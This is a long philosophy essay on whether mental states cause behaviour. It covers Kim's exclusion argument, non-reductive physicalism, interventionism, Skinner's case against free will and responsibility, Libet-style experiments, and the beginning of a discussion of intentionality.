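Anscombe's account would survive best. The man at the pump would still be poisoning the household on purpose, because that is how he understands what he is doing. But suppose he stops when someone tells him that the family moved out last week. An Anscombean who agreed with Skinner could not say that a change in the man's beliefs made him stop. She would need another explanation of why his arms stop just when his understanding of what he is doing changes.

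## Whether brain causes leave mental causes any work

Henry Yin's rats pressed a lever less or kept pressing it, depending on which part of the brain he had damaged. Such results count against Skinner, who looked for the causes of behaviour outside the animal. But they also raise doubt about whether beliefs and desires cause behaviour. If nerve cells can account for every movement of a thirsty woman's legs as she walks to a jug, her belief that it contains water may play no part in causing those movements.

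### How firing neurons realise an intention

Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded from individual neurons in monkeys, in a brain region that encodes plans for reaching. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. List and Menzies (2009) use this work as their main example in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes give the same average. A monkey could therefore intend to reach for the same piece of fruit on two occasions while its neurons fired in different patterns.

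Philosophers say that each of these patterns *realises* the intention, meaning that a monkey whose neurons fire in that way thereby has the intention. The intention also *supervenes* on the firing, which means that the intention cannot differ unless the firing differs too. The firing can differ, however, while the intention stays the same.

Many philosophers think that every mental property supervenes on physical properties but is not identical to any of them, because different physical properties can realise it. They also think that mental properties cause behaviour. This combination of views is called *non-reductive physicalism*, and its critics doubt that it is consistent.

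### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson defended an early version in "Mental Events" (1970). He started from three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

The third principle is plausible because things outside psychology can always interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends to raise her hand but doesn't, because a lump of plaster falls from the ceiling and hits her on the head. The laws of basic physics might have no such exceptions, because nothing lies outside their scope.

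Davidson thought all three principles were true. Suppose the woman's decision to get up causes her legs to move. A strict law covers the two events, by the second principle, and it is not a psychological law, by the third. It must be a physical law, so the decision must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. The theory is a *monism* because it recognises only one kind of event, and *anomalous* because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws. It implies that each decision is a brain event, but not that all decisions to get up are the same kind of brain event.

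Critics objected that Davidson's theory makes the decision a cause only because of its physical properties. If someone drops a square paperweight into soft clay, the paperweight's shape and mass explain the dent, but its colour is irrelevant. On Davidson's theory, the law connecting the decision with the movement involves only physical properties, so the fact that the event was a decision to get up seems as irrelevant to the movement as the paperweight's colour is to the dent.

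Davidson replied in 1993 that causation relates events, however we describe them, and that events do not cause things "in virtue of" some of their properties. But we can sensibly ask whether the paperweight would have made the same dent if it had been blue, or round. We can likewise ask whether the woman's legs would have moved if the event in her brain had not been a decision, and Davidson's theory does not answer that question.

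### Kim's exclusion argument

In Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, a twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn, pointing and giving orders. Lights come on across the town and the courthouse clock booms. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses this scene to show why we would think the boy deluded if he believed he was making these things happen. The clock's cogwheels would have made it boom whatever he did.

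The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists have to regard the woman's decision in much the same way. His argument has these steps:

1. Mental properties are not physical properties.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. An effect with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, except in rare cases of overdetermination.
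4. Ordinary behaviour is not overdetermined by a mental and a physical cause.
5. So mental properties do not cause behaviour.

*Overdetermination* occurs when two independent processes are each enough to cause the same effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a house that burns down because lightning strikes it just as a lit match falls into the rubbish.

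Kim thought that mental properties could not cause other mental properties either. For the thought of the jug to make the woman think of the tap, it has to cause a brain state that realises the second thought. But that brain state is a physical effect, so it already has a sufficient physical cause.

Like Kim, Skinner argued that another cause makes the mental one redundant, but he placed that sufficient cause earlier, in the environment. Kim's principle does not support Skinner, because it covers only causes that occur at the same time. Kim added this restriction so that the first domino in a row would not exclude the second as a cause. The brain state in Kim's argument occurs at the same time as the decision it realises, so it is not an earlier link in a chain that runs through the decision. This also makes Kim's argument harder to test. The experiments on thirsty mice could change the middle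 link of Skinner's chain and leave the first alone, but nobody can remove a decision and leave the brain state that realises it. Even if Kim's argument succeeds, it leaves the causes of behaviour in the head rather than moving them into the environment.

### Mental states as brain states

Kim's first premise is false if mental states are identical to brain states. The decision and the brain state that supposedly competes with it would then be one cause with two names, just as water and H₂O are one substance.

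The usual objection to identifying mental states with brain states is multiple realisation. People and sharks can both be hungry for fish, although their nervous systems are very different. If hunger were identical to a particular kind of neural activity in people, it could not occur in an animal that lacked that activity. Even in one person, a belief can last from childhood to middle age while the neurons that underlie it change.

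A defender of the identity theory can reply that human hunger is one neural property and shark hunger is another. Hunger then remains a cause, but it becomes harder to say what hungry people and hungry sharks have in common. Alternatively, the defender can look for a less detailed physical property. The monkey's intention is not identical to one exact sequence of spikes, but it might be identical to an average firing rate, which is just as physical.

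Kim thought something like the first reply worked for beliefs and desires. To want a drink is to be in a state that has certain causes and effects, and in a human some neural state fits that description. He did not think anyone could define a feeling this way, because its causes and effects leave out what it is like to have it. On his view, the woman's desire for a drink could move her while the dry feeling in her mouth did nothing. Skinner held a similar view of the feeling but would have rejected the claim about the desire.

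### Gaps in physics, or two causes at once

Few philosophers reject the second premise. The conservation of energy seems to leave no room for a mind to move matter, and physiologists have traced many movements back to nerve cells without finding a gap in the physical causes. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that we should give up the premise if it threatens explanations by belief and desire, since we have better reason to trust those explanations than any metaphysical principle. Her argument may be a good reason to think that Kim's argument goes wrong somewhere, but it does not show that the second premise is false.

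The second premise also allows a physical effect to have a mental cause in addition to its sufficient physical one. The third and fourth premises rule this out. They are plausible if the two causes would be independent, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if an immaterial soul and a brain state were each sufficient for every movement a person made. Stephen Schiffer also found such redundancy hard to believe, since it would be bad design.

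But there is no coincidence if the brain state realises the decision, because the brain state then cannot occur without the decision. Some non-reductive physicalists therefore accept that both are causes. Kim claimed that his principle was intuitive, but *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports that people without philosophical training are generally willing to count both a property and its realiser as causes. These intuitions cannot settle what causes what, but they make it hard to treat the third premise as obvious.

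### Yablo's pigeon

Yablo gives a reason to prefer the mental cause. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and only red things is shown a scarlet target and pecks it. The target's being scarlet is enough to make the pigeon peck, so by Kim's principle its redness should have no effect. Yet the pigeon seems to be responding to the redness, since it would have pecked at a crimson target too.

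Yablo's explanation is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about but no more than the effect requires. He defines this using a notion of screening off that doesn't involve probabilities. One candidate cause *x* screens off another, *y*, if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. The pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so the target's redness screens off its being scarlet. If the experimenter had trained the pigeon to peck only at scarlet things, it would not have pecked at another shade of red, and the target's being scarlet would have been the better candidate.

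Yablo thinks pain is related to a brain state roughly as red is related to scarlet. Someone in pain would still have winced if a slightly different brain state had realised the pain, so the pain is more proportional to the wince than that brain state is.

*Crimson brain, red mind* disputes the comparison. Nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but the paper argues that the physical realisers of a mental state need not exclude each other in this way. It may be right that brain states are not related to mental states as shades are to colours, but the point about wincing requires only the weaker claim that the pain could have occurred with a different realiser and the same result.

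### List and Menzies's test

List and Menzies turn proportionality into a test that does not rely on the comparison with colours. The presence of a property *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* when both of these are true:

*F* is present □→ *G* is present

*F* is absent □→ *G* is absent

As before, □→ means "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". Suppose a drug cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, but not at lower doses, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. As the cause of his recovery, "more than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because he would also have recovered on 200 mg. "At least 150 mg" meets both.

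Suppose a monkey's neurons can fire in three patterns. N1 and N2 both realise the intention to reach for a piece of fruit, while N3 does not. On this occasion the pattern is N1 and the monkey reaches, but N2 or N3 could easily have occurred instead. The table shows two ways the monkey's nervous system might work.

| Pattern | Intends to reach? | Reaches in system A? | Reaches in system B? |
|---|---|---|---|
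| N1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| N3 | No | No | No |

In system A, the monkey reaches whenever it has the intention and never without it, so the intention passes both conditions. N1 is sufficient for the reaching, so it passes the first condition, but it fails the second because without N1 the monkey might have been in N2 and would still have reached. So the intention, rather than N1, makes the difference. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion* because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

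The result reverses in system B. The intention fails the first condition, because a monkey in N2 has the intention but does not reach. N1 meets both conditions, because the monkey reaches with N1 and does not reach without it. This is the *upwards exclusion* that Kim had in mind. Whether the mental state or its realiser makes the difference is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether it matters which pattern realises the intention.

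The answer also depends on which alternatives are close to what actually happened. Suppose that N2 is a remote possibility in system B, so that a monkey with the intention would almost certainly be in N1, but that N2 would still have occurred if N1 had not. Then the intention and N1 both pass, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies think that small changes in realisation normally count as close, because researchers in sciences such as psychology look for causal relations that hold however the properties involved are realised. That is reasonable for the timing of a few spikes, but less obvious for large differences between brains. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and proposes an alternative based on Yablo's work, which casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle fails for difference-making.

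The test does not show that the mind does something the brain does not. If the monkey's average firing rate reaches a certain level exactly when the monkey has the intention, that rate also meets both conditions in system A. The test rules out N1 because it is too detailed, not because it is neural. Someone who thinks the intention *is* the firing rate can therefore accept every result in the table.

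Kim would also have said that the test concerns the wrong relation, because he thought mental causation required production, not just dependence. List and Menzies complain that neither Kim nor Anscombe, whom he cited, explained what production is. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not getting pregnant. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, similarly argues that the exclusion argument does not fit any systematic view of causation.

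But the lack of a definition does not make production an empty idea. Suzy's rock plainly produced the smashing of the bottle, and we needed the idea of production to identify thirst as the woman's reason for walking to the table, since her curiosity about the letter would also have got her there. List and Menzies set such cases aside. A non-reductive physicalist can say that her thirst was her reason because the brain state that realised it produced the walk, while the one that realised her curiosity did not. Kim would have asked why the thirst should get any credit for this. Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* quotes his complaint that a mental property would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains". The physicalist's best answer is that the thirst and its realiser, unlike Suzy and Billy, are not rivals, so giving credit to one does not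 take it away from the other.

### Intervening on a mind

Many philosophers have turned to *interventionism*, which James Woodward developed most fully. On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while the other relevant variables stay fixed. The intervention must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. For example, we can test whether a barometer's needle causes storms by moving the needle by hand. If we change the air pressure instead, the needle will move and a storm may follow, but the pressure will have caused both.

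This seems to favour mental causes. People change one another's beliefs all the time, and behaviour changes as a result. Baumgartner argued that Woodward's original definitions imply the opposite:

1. An intention supervenes on a pattern of firing, so anything that changes the intention changes the pattern.
2. The pattern causes the reaching by a route that does not go through the intention.
3. A proper intervention on the intention must not affect the reaching by any such route.
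4. So there can be no proper intervention on the intention, and it does not cause the reaching.

This argument needs less than Kim's does. The firing has to be a cause of the reaching, but not a sufficient one.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward argues that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. We can hold air pressure fixed when testing a barometer's effects because the needle could move without a change in pressure. But an intention cannot change while everything that realises it stays the same, so it makes no sense to hold its realisers fixed when testing its effects. Woodward therefore does not require an intervention on a property to leave its realisers unchanged. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) argues that such a requirement would make every upper-level variable causally inert.

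Woodward compares the mind with total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density and high-density cholesterol. Nobody can change the total while holding both components fixed, yet nobody concludes that the total has no effect on heart disease. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, accepts that the amended definitions make mental causes possible, but he doubts the comparison. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its two components, whereas non-reductive physicalists deny that the mind can be reduced to the brain. If the mind and brain are distinct, a change in the brain might account for the whole effect on behaviour, even though no experiment could separate the two.

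Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol prevents it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which component goes up. Total cholesterol is like the intention in system B in this respect. An intervention on an intention has a definite effect only if the intention's different realisers lead to much the same behaviour, as they do in system A.

Alexander Gebharter revived the objection in 2017 using probabilities. Once we know that the monkey is in N1, learning that it has the intention tells us nothing more about whether it will reach:

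P(reaches | N1 and intention) = P(reaches | N1)

So N1 screens off the intention, in the same sense that thirst screened off deprivation. Stern and Eva (2020) reply in *Antireductionist Interventionism* that Gebharter's argument depends on assumptions that interventionists need not accept. There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the equation shows the intention has no effect. A monkey in N1 always has the intention, so the equation would hold whatever the intention did. In system A, the intention also screens off N1, because a monkey with the intention reaches regardless of which pattern it is in. By this standard, each would make the other redundant.

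### Viruses, prices and hearts

If Kim's argument works for minds, it seems to work for much else. Cold weather keeps people indoors, where viruses spread more easily, and a rise in interest rates makes people borrow less. Physical particles realise the people, viruses and banks involved. If every movement of those particles has a sufficient physical cause, premise 3 should leave epidemiology and economics with no causes to study.

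Kim replied that large things can have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can break a toe, though none of its molecules could. The table's mass does not compete with its molecules' masses as a cause, because it is a property of the table and not of any molecule. An intention and its neural realiser, by contrast, are both properties of the same monkey, so they can still compete.

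This reply works for mass but not for being money. Paper notes and electronic balances can both be money, and each also has the physical property that realises its being money. To save economic causes, Kim would have to identify being money, on each occasion, with its realiser. He was willing to do this for biological properties, but then beliefs and desires can be treated the same way. Only feelings could not be, if Kim was right that nobody can define them by what they do.

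Ned Block took this worry further, arguing that if physics has no lowest level, then by Kim's reasoning causal powers would pass down from each level to the next without end, and nothing would cause anything. Holubenko, writing in 2024, defends Kim and argues that none of Block's objections removes the contradictions that Kim found in non-reductive physicalism. But even if those contradictions remain, Kim's reasoning is in trouble if it also rules out causes that he wanted to keep.

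### Measuring how much each level contributes

In 2025, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed a way to calculate how much each scale of description contributes to a system's causal workings. His theory uses two quantities that resemble List and Menzies's conditions but come in degrees. *Sufficiency* is the probability of the effect given the cause. *Necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect without that cause.

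Suppose N1, N2 and N3 are equally probable. In system A, the intention scores 1 on both quantities, while N1 scores 1 for sufficiency but only 0.5 for necessity, because the monkey also reaches in one of the two other patterns. In system B, N1 scores 1 on both, while the intention drops to 0.5 for sufficiency. These scores match the earlier conclusions, but they can also describe a nervous system that falls between the two.

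They depend on how probable the alternatives are, just as the earlier verdicts depended on which alternatives were close. If N2 were a hundred times rarer than N3, N1's necessity in system A would rise to about 0.99, and the intention would have almost no advantage over it. To find out how much an intention contributes, researchers would therefore need to know how often different neural patterns realise it and what each pattern makes the animal do.

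## Free will and responsibility without mental causes

Skinner thought that people do not deserve praise or blame for what they do, and in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he argued that society should change accordingly.

### Credit and hidden causes

In the book, Skinner attacks "autonomous man", his term for the inner agent to whom people attribute behaviour when they can see no outside cause for it. On the traditional view, as he describes it, this agent's behaviour has no cause, so society can hold him responsible and punish him justly.

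1. People invoke an inner agent only to explain behaviour whose causes they do not know.
2. Science is finding those causes in people's genes and environments.
3. So credit and blame will pass from people to their environments.
4. Society should therefore design environments in which people behave well, instead of praising and punishing them.

To support the first step, Skinner pointed out that people get less credit when the causes of their behaviour are easy to see. In passages that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he describes television speakers who hide the prompter and lecturers who sneak glances at their notes. He expected that as the causes of behaviour became better known, almost no achievements would be left for anyone to take credit for.

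But only some causes reduce credit. The notes count against the lecturer because they show that he is not speaking from memory. Ten years of studying the subject would also be a cause of his performance, but an audience that learned of it would probably admire him more. People seem to withhold credit when a cause makes someone's own abilities unnecessary, and Skinner gave no good reason to think that every cause does this.

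Skinner thought that other people and the physical world already control everyone, so the practical choice is between kinds of control. A slave who works to escape the whip and a wage-earner who works to get paid are both controlled, but only the slave has a reason to run away. Skinner also worried about rewards that do harm later, and he thought a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolted would be worse than one that provoked resistance. He objected to punishment partly because it leaves the offender to work out for himself how to behave well.

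### Chomsky's reply

In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, the American linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) replied that no established result supported these conclusions. Skinner claimed that science had shown that the environment controls behaviour and would inevitably show this more fully. Chomsky found no evidence for the first claim and thought the second was dogma, because scientists cannot know in advance what they will discover. He suggested that even someone who knew all of a person's genes and history might be able to predict very little of what she would do. Skinner had also argued that physics advanced when it stopped attributing wishes to falling rocks. Chomsky answered that rocks have no wishes, so the comparison supports Skinner only if people have no wishes either.

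Chomsky also argued that Skinner's technical terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. When Skinner translated "you ought to read *David Copperfield*" as "you will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*", he probably meant that you would enjoy it. That may be true, but experiments on pigeons do not support it. Chomsky applied the same point to Skinner's own book, which Skinner wrote to persuade readers to give behavioural technologists more scope. Reading the book cannot reinforce that behaviour, because nobody came to read it by giving technologists more scope.

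Skinner had an account of persuasion that doesn't treat the persuasive words as a reinforcer. Someone who often crosses frozen lakes learns to walk confidently on some surfaces and cautiously on others. According to Skinner, an assurance that the ice is safe leads that person to treat it like the surfaces they walk on confidently. This is a reasonable account of a simple assurance, but it doesn't explain why a good argument is more persuasive than the same sentences in random order. Skinner said of deduction only that it depends on a much longer verbal history, an answer Chomsky called hand-waving.

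Chomsky agreed that threats and rewards can control people. But someone who obeys a tyrant is still choosing to obey, and some people refuse, whereas a man falling from a tower has no such choice. Evidence that circumstances limit people's freedom, even severely, is therefore not evidence that people have none.

### Determinism and bypassing

Skinner's case against autonomous man combines two claims. The first is *determinism*, the view that the state of the world at any earlier time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything people do. The second, which philosophers call *bypassing*, is that people's thoughts and wants do not cause what they do. He repeated the second claim in this book, denying that a feeling is the reason a person acts to get what he wants.

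The best-known argument that determinism is incompatible with free will comes from Peter van Inwagen (1975), in *Incompatibility of Free Will*. He imagines a judge who could save a criminal from execution by raising his hand at a certain time. After calm deliberation, the judge leaves it down. Let *P*₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before the judge was born, *P* a complete description of it at the time of his decision, and *L* all the laws of physics. In outline, the argument is:

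1. If determinism is true, *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, *P* would have been false.
3. So if determinism is true and he could have raised his hand, he could have made it false that *P*₀ and *L* are both true.
4. He could not have changed what happened before his birth, so he would have had to be able to make *L* false.
5. Nobody can make a law of physics false.
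6. So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

This is a serious argument, but it does not imply that the judge's deliberation had no effect. His hand may have stayed down because he concluded that the criminal should die. Bypassing could also occur without determinism. If chance events in the judge's brain settled what his hand did, and his deliberation had no influence on them, his decision would be both undetermined and ineffective.

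*Compatibilists* think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Their theories generally distinguish free actions from others by how the person's mind produces them, so most of these theories would fail if actions bypassed the mind.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) contrasts two drug addicts. Both want the drug and both always take it. One hates his addiction. He also wants to refrain, and he wants *that* desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a *second-order volition*. The other addict has no preference about which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to animals and very young children.

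The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, Frankfurt says that a person exercises free will by making his will match his second-order volitions. He can do this even if all his desires, including the second-order ones, have causes that go back before his birth.

Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves, or would move, them all the way to action. If desires never move anyone, nobody has a will in this sense. The unwilling addict's struggle would be an illusion, since neither of his conflicting desires could affect whether he takes the drug.

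Frankfurt also denied that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise. In his counterexamples, as Greenspan explains, someone acts for his own reasons, unaware that other causes would have had the same effect. Suppose a neuroscientist is watching van Inwagen's judge and will paralyse his arm if he is about to raise it. The judge decides by himself to leave it down, so the neuroscientist does nothing. The judge seems responsible for the execution although he could not have prevented it. Whether his hand stayed down did not *depend* on his decision, but his decision still produced that outcome, much as Suzy's rock broke the bottle when Billy's was right behind. So on Frankfurt's view, responsibility without alternatives still requires mental causes, and in this case they must produce the outcome.

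### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed another compatibilist theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their view, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. To test whether the mechanism responds, we keep it the same and change the reasons. Suppose the thirsty woman drinks the last of the water in the house. If she would have left it had someone told her it was for a sick child, the mechanism responds to that reason. If she had a compulsion to drink, she might have drunk it anyway. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognising reasons, including moral ones, but only some capacity to act on them, since people often do what they know they shouldn't.

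Determinism is no obstacle to passing this test, because the test concerns what she would do in different circumstances. Bypassing might seem to be no obstacle either. Skinner could say that the warning would have stopped her because of her history with warnings, and would also have produced a thought about the child as a by-product. Her behaviour would then change with the reasons, as the test requires.

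But Fischer and Ravizza require the woman to recognise a reason and act on it. If her recognition has no effect on what she does, she resembles a thermostat that also has thoughts. They could drop this requirement and keep only the pattern of behaviour, but their theory would then lose much of what made her seem more responsible than the thermostat.

### What people take determinism to mean

In a study published in 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described to participants a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. Most participants denied that anyone there could be fully morally responsible, which suggests that ordinary people think determinism rules out responsibility. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suspected that many participants were imagining something other than determinism.

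In experiments published from 2010 onwards, Nahmias and Murray described deterministic universes to participants and asked about free will and responsibility. They also asked whether the inhabitants would do what they did regardless of what they wanted, believed or decided. Determinism does not imply this bypassing of mental states, but many participants agreed that it would occur, and those who did were much more likely to deny free will and responsibility. Nahmias and Murray concluded that people who seem to reject compatibilism are often reacting to bypassing.

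David Rose and Nichols disputed the direction of this effect in 2013. The data better fitted statistical models in which people first judged that nobody in such a universe was free and then inferred that decisions had no effect. In further studies, many participants denied that people in a deterministic universe made decisions at all, although most accepted that these people could see things. So people may think that a decision has to be undetermined to count as a decision. The experiments show that people closely connect the two ideas, which may be one reason Skinner could move from one to the other without much resistance.

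### Libet's clock

Experiments can help answer whether thoughts are bypassed. In 1983, the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues had volunteers watch a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and the researchers averaged the recordings from about forty movements at a time.

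The averages showed a slow build-up called the *readiness potential*, which other researchers had discovered in the 1960s. When people had not planned when to move, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the urge they reported came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts to bring about a voluntary movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. He thought the person could still consciously veto the movement in the time that remained.

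An earlier brain event does not by itself make the conscious intention redundant, since the brain event could cause the intention, which then causes the action. Libet's result is a problem mainly for those who think a free decision must begin with a conscious event that no earlier brain activity led to.

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner defended a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He argued that people feel they have willed an action when a thought of it comes just before it, the thought matches the action, and no other cause is obvious. In his view, unconscious processes produce the action and may separately produce the thought. Skinner also traced thoughts and actions to a common source, but Wegner places that source inside the brain.

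In an experiment that Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, a participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a computer cursor over pictures of small objects. On some trials, the confederate secretly stopped the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants who heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds or less before the stop were more inclined to say they had intended the stop than those who heard it half a minute before or just afterwards. This is good evidence that people can be mistaken about whether they caused something, but much weaker evidence that they always are, just as optical illusions do not show that nobody ever sees anything.

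### Noise and decisions that matter

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential is largely an effect of averaging. In their model, activity *x* in the brain's motor system changes from moment to moment by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push and the leak balance when *x* is near *I*/*k*, a little below the threshold for moving. Random fluctuations take *x* over the threshold at unpredictable times.

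Researchers who look only at the brain activity before each movement will find a build-up, even if the activity is mostly random. Similarly, if someone filmed a harbour wall and kept only the few seconds before each wave came over it, the water would always be rising. The build-up therefore need not reflect an earlier decision to move. If the model is right, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge to move.

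The model also predicts that, because activity fluctuates all the time, people will respond faster to a signal that happens to come when activity is near the threshold. Schurger and colleagues tested this by sometimes interrupting participants with a click, which was their cue to move at once. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun before the click, although participants could not have known when it would come.

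Some evidence fits less easily. In a 2011 study, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients doing a version of Libet's task. Using 256 neurons, they could predict the urge to move with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported it. But in 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues showed that spontaneous fluctuations in a simulated network of spiking neurons can produce such slow build-ups of activity. Their model predicted that neurons whose activity later rises together should fire in related ways before the rise, and they confirmed this in recordings from human patients.

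Libet's volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with choices that mattered. Participants pressed a key to choose between two charities. In some blocks of trials, the charity they chose could receive $1,000, while in others each charity could receive $500 regardless of their choice. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or nearly so, before the ones that mattered.

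The study had only 18 participants, and failing to find a signal in scalp recordings doesn't show that nothing in the brain came before the choice. But the result makes it risky to draw conclusions about the judge's decision from the timing of finger twitches. In a meta-analysis, Moritz Braun and colleagues (2021) found that Libet's order of events generally holds up, but that few studies had measured the crucial interval between brain activity and reported intention.

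On Schurger's model, conscious intentions need not come too late to cause movements, but the model doesn't show that they do cause them. Crossing the threshold might cause both the movement and the awareness of an urge. Some better evidence comes from experiments that change people's intentions. In 1997, Sheina Orbell and colleagues asked some women to write down when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps in the next month. Among women who strongly intended to do it, all who had made this plan reported doing so, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not. A Skinnerian could call the written plan a verbal stimulus. Still, the women made the plans themselves, and what they did later depended on whether they had made one. The study doesn't show whether they had to be conscious of the plan when they acted on it.

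### List's open choices

Christian List, who devised the difference-making test with Menzies, has tried to answer both van Inwagen and those who think brain activity leaves no causal role for the mind. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he argues that free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions, and that people have all three even if physics is deterministic.

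Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee. Her state of mind could be realised by two physical states, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The laws of physics lead from *p*₁ to her choosing tea and from *p*₂ to her choosing coffee. Her state of mind therefore has two possible futures, although each physical state has only one. List thinks "could have chosen coffee" is a claim about agents, so we should assess it at the level where agents appear. That level is psychology, since physics has no concept of an agent, and at the psychological level her choice is open.

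The main objection is that the woman is in one of the two physical states. If it is *p*₁, she is going to choose tea, and coffee seems possible only because the psychological description leaves out physical detail. List replies that this detail is not part of psychology, and that higher-level possibilities are as real as higher-level causes. But the outcome of a coin toss can also be open at the level of heads and tails while physics fixes how the coin will land. List can correctly say that the coin is not an agent and has no intentions, but then openness is only part of what makes a choice free. Openness may even be a problem, because if the woman's state of mind is the same in *p*₁ and *p*₂, nothing in her mind explains why she chose tea instead of coffee. That doesn't matter much for a drink, but it would be worrying if the judge's decision were open in the same way after he had finished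 deliberating.

### Resentment without a theory

Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) approaches responsibility through the way people react to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar feelings *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the good or ill will people show in their actions.

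Some excuses remove resentment by showing that there was no ill will, as when a man who stepped on your hand did not know it was there, or was pushed. Others lead us to stop treating the person as someone to resent at all, because he is a small child or severely deluded. We then take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Neither kind of excuse would apply to everyone if determinism were true, because determinism does not imply that everyone who causes an injury does so in ignorance, or that everyone is deluded. Strawson also thought that people could not give up reactive attitudes such as resentment for the sake of a theory, and that if they could choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose.

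Strawson's argument is a good answer to someone who thinks we shouldn't resent anyone until physicists have settled whether determinism is true. It is less clear that it answers Skinner, who also denied that ill will causes what people do, because the argument takes for granted that people sometimes act out of ill will. Suppose a man's contempt is only a by-product of whatever made him tread on your hand. You might still resent the contempt, since people mind what others feel about them. But his treading on your hand would be a sign of contempt only because both had the same cause, and it would be false to say that he did it out of contempt.

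Skinner's proposal amounts to taking the objective attitude towards everyone. Strawson thought that people could do this for a while, to escape the strain of a relationship or out of curiosity, but not all the time. He also thought that such a recommendation could be addressed only to the powerful. Skinner said that the designers of a culture should belong to the group they control. But they would still have to reason with one another about the design, and Strawson thought that nobody can really reason with a person while taking a wholly objective attitude towards them.

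## How what a thought is about could affect behaviour

People who reason with one another rely on what their words mean. If someone tells the thirsty woman that the jug is empty, she stays in her chair, apparently because of what the sentence is about. Even if her belief is a state of her brain, and such states move her legs, it is unclear how the belief's being *about* the jug could help to move them.

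### Sentences about minds

The philosopher Franz Brentano claimed in 1874 that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Chisholm restated this in *Perceiving* as a claim about sentences. "Diogenes sits in his tub" can be true only if there is a tub, but "Diogenes looked for an honest man" can be true even if there are no honest men. He gave three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence intentional.

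1. The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits it. The sentence about the honest man has this mark.
2. The sentence contains a clause such as "there are tigers in India", and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" has this mark.
3. Replacing a name with another name for the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false. In 1944, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

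The denial matters because of sentences like "He is able to visit India". This sentence doesn't imply that he will go, but its denial implies that he won't, so the sentence is not intentional.

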